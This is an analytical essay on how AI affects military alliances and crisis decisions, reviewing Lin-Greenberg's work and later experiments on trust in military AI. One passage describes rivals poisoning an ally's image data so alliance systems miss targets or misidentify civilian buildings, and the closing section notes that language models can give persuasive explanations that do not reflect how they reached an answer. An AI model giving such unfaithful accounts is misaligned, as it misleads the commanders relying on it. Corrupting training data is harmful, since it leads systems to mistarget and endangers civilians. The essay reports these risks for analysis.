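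## How AI affects alliances and crisis decisions

While he was still publishing his drone experiments on remote-controlled restraint, Lin-Greenberg also began studying AI-enabled systems, in which software does part of a task that people used to do, such as identifying targets in satellite images. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he asks how such systems would affect military alliances. He reasons from theories of alliance politics and historical cases and ran no experiment, so the article can explain why a problem might arise, but not how often it would or how much it would matter.

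Lin-Greenberg expects AI to worsen the long-standing problems that make allies slow to act together. Each government answers to its own voters, and each fears both that its allies will abandon it in a crisis and that they will drag it into someone else's war.

### Obstacles to fighting together

During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, many members had few precision-guided weapons or lacked the training to use them, so a few allies carried out most of the campaign. Lin-Greenberg expects a similar split over AI. Members with AI would do more of the work and resent it, and members without it might be unable to contribute at all. NATO still won in Kosovo, which suggests that an alliance can survive such a split.

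Some governments could afford the technology but might face opposition at home. In a survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. South Korea and Germany both host large American bases, and either government might object to the use of such weapons on its territory.

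Sharing data is a harder problem. Software learns to recognise a missile site from many pictures of known sites, and it needs a steady supply of new pictures once it is in use. Allies usually give each other finished intelligence reports, which leave out most of the technical detail. They may be unwilling to share raw images and intercepted signals, which show exactly what a country's sensors can and cannot detect. In the Vietnam War, the United States withheld intelligence from South Vietnam, partly because it feared that communist sympathisers would pass it to the enemy. Even willing allies would have to find the data, move them off classified networks and convert them to a common format. The US military has trouble doing this with its own drone video, which is stored on several networks in different formats.

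Pooling data also gives a rival more ways to interfere with an alliance's systems. A rival could slip false or altered images into one ally's files, a tactic known as data poisoning, and cause systems across the alliance to overlook military targets or mistake civilian buildings for them. It would presumably start with the ally whose networks were easiest to enter. A rival could also fake orders from a senior commander. Criminals did something similar in 2019, when they cloned the voice of a British energy executive and got an employee to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lin-Greenberg thinks multinational forces are especially vulnerable to false orders because their officers may not know each other's procedures well enough to notice anything wrong.

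### Obstacles to deciding together

AI shortens the time between detecting a target and having to decide how to respond. In one American exercise, a space-based sensor detected a simulated enemy ship, the network automatically sent another sensor to identify it, and software chose the best available platform to attack it. A single government can decide quickly whether to fire, but several governments have to agree first, and by the time they do, the missile launchers they might target may have left their base and dispersed.

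NATO has faced this kind of time pressure before. Until 1978, its analysts estimated that the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an attack on Western Europe, which left NATO a week to choose a response. As Soviet-bloc forces modernised, the estimate fell to 14 days and the time to choose a response fell to four. NATO adapted, but its ministers could still meet within four days, which they cannot do when software delivers a target within minutes.

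Governments may also disagree about whether to trust the software's analysis. A commander can ask a human analyst to justify a conclusion, but even researchers often cannot explain how a neural network reached its answer. In a 2018 survey, 13 per cent of respondents in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States, 40 per cent in Poland and 43 per cent in Turkey. Lin-Greenberg infers that some allies' officials would be slower than others to act on machine analysis. This inference is weak because the respondents were ordinary people answering about AI in general, years before most of them had used a chatbot. An officer who has trained with a particular system may see it differently.

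Finally, a rival could use AI to turn allies against each other. A fake video of a president questioning the value of the alliance would be most damaging during a crisis, particularly if the president had said similar things before. Governments would lose time checking the video and then persuading their publics that it was false.

### Remedies and their costs

Lin-Greenberg's first remedy is a formal agreement on what allies will share and what they will use AI for. The United States and Singapore began with disaster relief in 2019, which was politically easy but produces little of the data needed in a war. The 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States went much further. It committed them to exchange all raw intercepted communications continuously and without request, which takes more trust than most members of a large alliance have in each other.

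Allies also need common technical standards. NATO already has them for thousands of items, from refuelling equipment to satellite imagery. In Afghanistan it built a shared network for a force from more than three dozen countries, whose computers mostly couldn't communicate with each other before. Lin-Greenberg concedes that connecting computers is very different from building AI systems that work together.

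Secure multiparty computation might help where governments refuse to reveal their data. It lets them calculate a joint result while each keeps its own figures hidden. Suppose three allies want to know how many missile launchers they have found in total, each in a different area:

1. Each ally splits its count into three random-looking numbers that add up to it. It keeps one and sends one to each partner.
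2. Each ally adds up the three numbers it now holds and announces the sum.
3. The three sums add up to the total number of launchers, although no ally has seen another's count.

Recognising targets in images requires a far more elaborate version of this and much more computing. Secrecy also makes it harder to notice that a rival has poisoned an ally's data, because nobody can inspect the data.

Governments can save time by delegating authority in advance. When NATO's warning time shrank, it gave senior commanders more power to order defensive measures without political approval. It later considered letting lower-level commanders fire at incoming ballistic missiles on their own authority. Lin-Greenberg suggests similar arrangements for operations at machine speed, but warns that junior commanders might use force in ways their governments do not want. Delegation also helps a rival who fakes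 orders, since more officers could act on a fake without checking with a superior. Missile defence is the easiest case for delegation, because the missile is already in the air. It is much riskier to let a commander bomb a launcher on the basis of a software prediction that it is about to fire.

### What allies had done by 2026

Lin-Greenberg was right that AI would speed up military operations. In 2019 the head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command was not yet willing to rely on AI to analyse drone video, the task for which the Pentagon had started Project Maven. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in an American army corps used Project Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly received in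 minutes information that used to take hours or days. But the United States fought that war alongside Israel alone, so it offers little evidence of how more than 30 NATO governments would cope with the same pace.

Allies have made slower progress on working together. In 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven for its own operational command. This gives members without such a system access to one through the alliance, but does not oblige them to share raw intelligence. In February 2025, Wasser and Wallin argued in *Build Allied AI or Risk Fighting Alone* that allies were each building up their own arsenals but still had to lay the foundations for using AI together.

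Governments have found it easier to agree on principles. By October 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which urges them to train personnel to understand what their systems can and cannot do. Such training might narrow differences in trust, but Lin-Greenberg had in mind a detailed agreement on data, which the declaration does not provide.

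Allied officers may think more alike than the 2018 survey of the public implied. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites research in which senior British officers judged military AI by largely the same criteria as their American counterparts. However, officers who share criteria can still differ in how much they trust a system.

### Machine analysis and machine accidents

Lin-Greenberg's 2020 article left two questions for later experiments: whether decision-makers trust information from AI more or less than information from other sources, and what happens if a rival blames a deadly attack on a faulty algorithm. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg addressed both in *Algorithms and Influence* (2022), using survey experiments on American national security experts.

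The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. They also thought an accident that killed American troops deserved retaliation more if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that practitioners are less forgiving of mistakes by machines than of similar mistakes by people.

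The first result could make a crisis safer or more dangerous. Hesitation helps if the analysis is wrong, but it delays the response if the analysis correctly warns of an attack. The second result is more worrying, because a government that wants to calm a crisis after an accident will naturally say that its software malfunctioned. American officials may judge a malfunction more harshly than human error, since they might reason that any armed force has operators who make mistakes, but the rival chose to deploy a weapon it could not control.

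### Newer experiments on trust in machines

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) supports the first result with evidence from people closer to the actual decision. The researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, who worked on the study, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when many civilians might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He cautions that this is a single study.

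A reader of Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, contrasted the experiment with reports from Gaza that Israeli operators had approved targets suggested by a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds, and wondered whether participants behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of certainty commanders had decided to accept. If so, the experiment may be sound but still miss what matters most in war, because officers may have orders to rely on a system they distrust.

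The number of recommendations also matters, because a force that trusts each one slightly less could still strike far more often if it receives many more of them. In Shereshevsky's example, human analysts identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Officers would have to reject more than 99 per cent of the system's recommendations to keep strikes at the old level. No experiment has found reluctance anywhere near that strong.

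People's reactions also depend on how much authority the AI has. Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. Participants had no AI, AI as an aid, or AI with the power to make decisions. The university's Wilder School reports that they hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. With AI as a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without it. This is in some tension with the 2022 finding that analysis by AI was enough to make experts more cautious. Whyte's participants may have seen using a tactical aid as a smaller commitment than acting on an AI's assessment of a rival.

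Kahn and her co-authors studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In May 2025, they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, up to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human analyst. They could change their answer after seeing it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

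In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent, but those figures include rounds in which the advice was correct. The estimates for rounds with incorrect advice are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but it made little difference to them whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human. That is a sensible way to treat advice, but the researchers cannot show that military training produced it, because the cadets already knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the public did.

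The paper's other main finding, that people are more prone to distrust correct AI advice than to follow incorrect advice, is harder to accept. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. The researchers say they considered only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions involved AI, so about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, whether or not it agreed with the cadet. The paper counts 516, which suggests that it included advice that agreed. Because the paper defines following advice as changing one's answer, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed would apparently count as having rejected the advice. The true rate of distrust could therefore be much lower.

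Lushenko asked more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, how much they would trust various military AI systems in a large war. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when it operated under international regulation. He presents this as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario described army forces using a new technology whose casualties and results were already known, so officers did not have to act on a machine's advice before knowing the outcome.

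Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that people first expect too much of a new technology, then trust it less than it deserves after disappointments, and eventually learn what it can do. The experts of 2022 might have been in the middle stage. But placing any group in a stage requires knowing how reliable the system was, which can't be determined from a survey about an imaginary system. The aircraft task at least had a right answer to check against.

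Both of Lin-Greenberg's studies predate ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the AI agents that followed. In 2020, he could assume that a commander had no way to ask a machine for its reasons. Today's language models can generate reasons on request, but these may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In the Israeli experiment, detailed information made officers as willing to act on a machine's recommendation as on a human's. A persuasive but false explanation might have the same effect.

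Language models could also be a new source of disagreement between allies. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested several models in simulated nuclear crises and found that they differed systematically in how they handled escalation. Two governments using different models could therefore receive conflicting advice, even if they shared all their data and agreed on every format.
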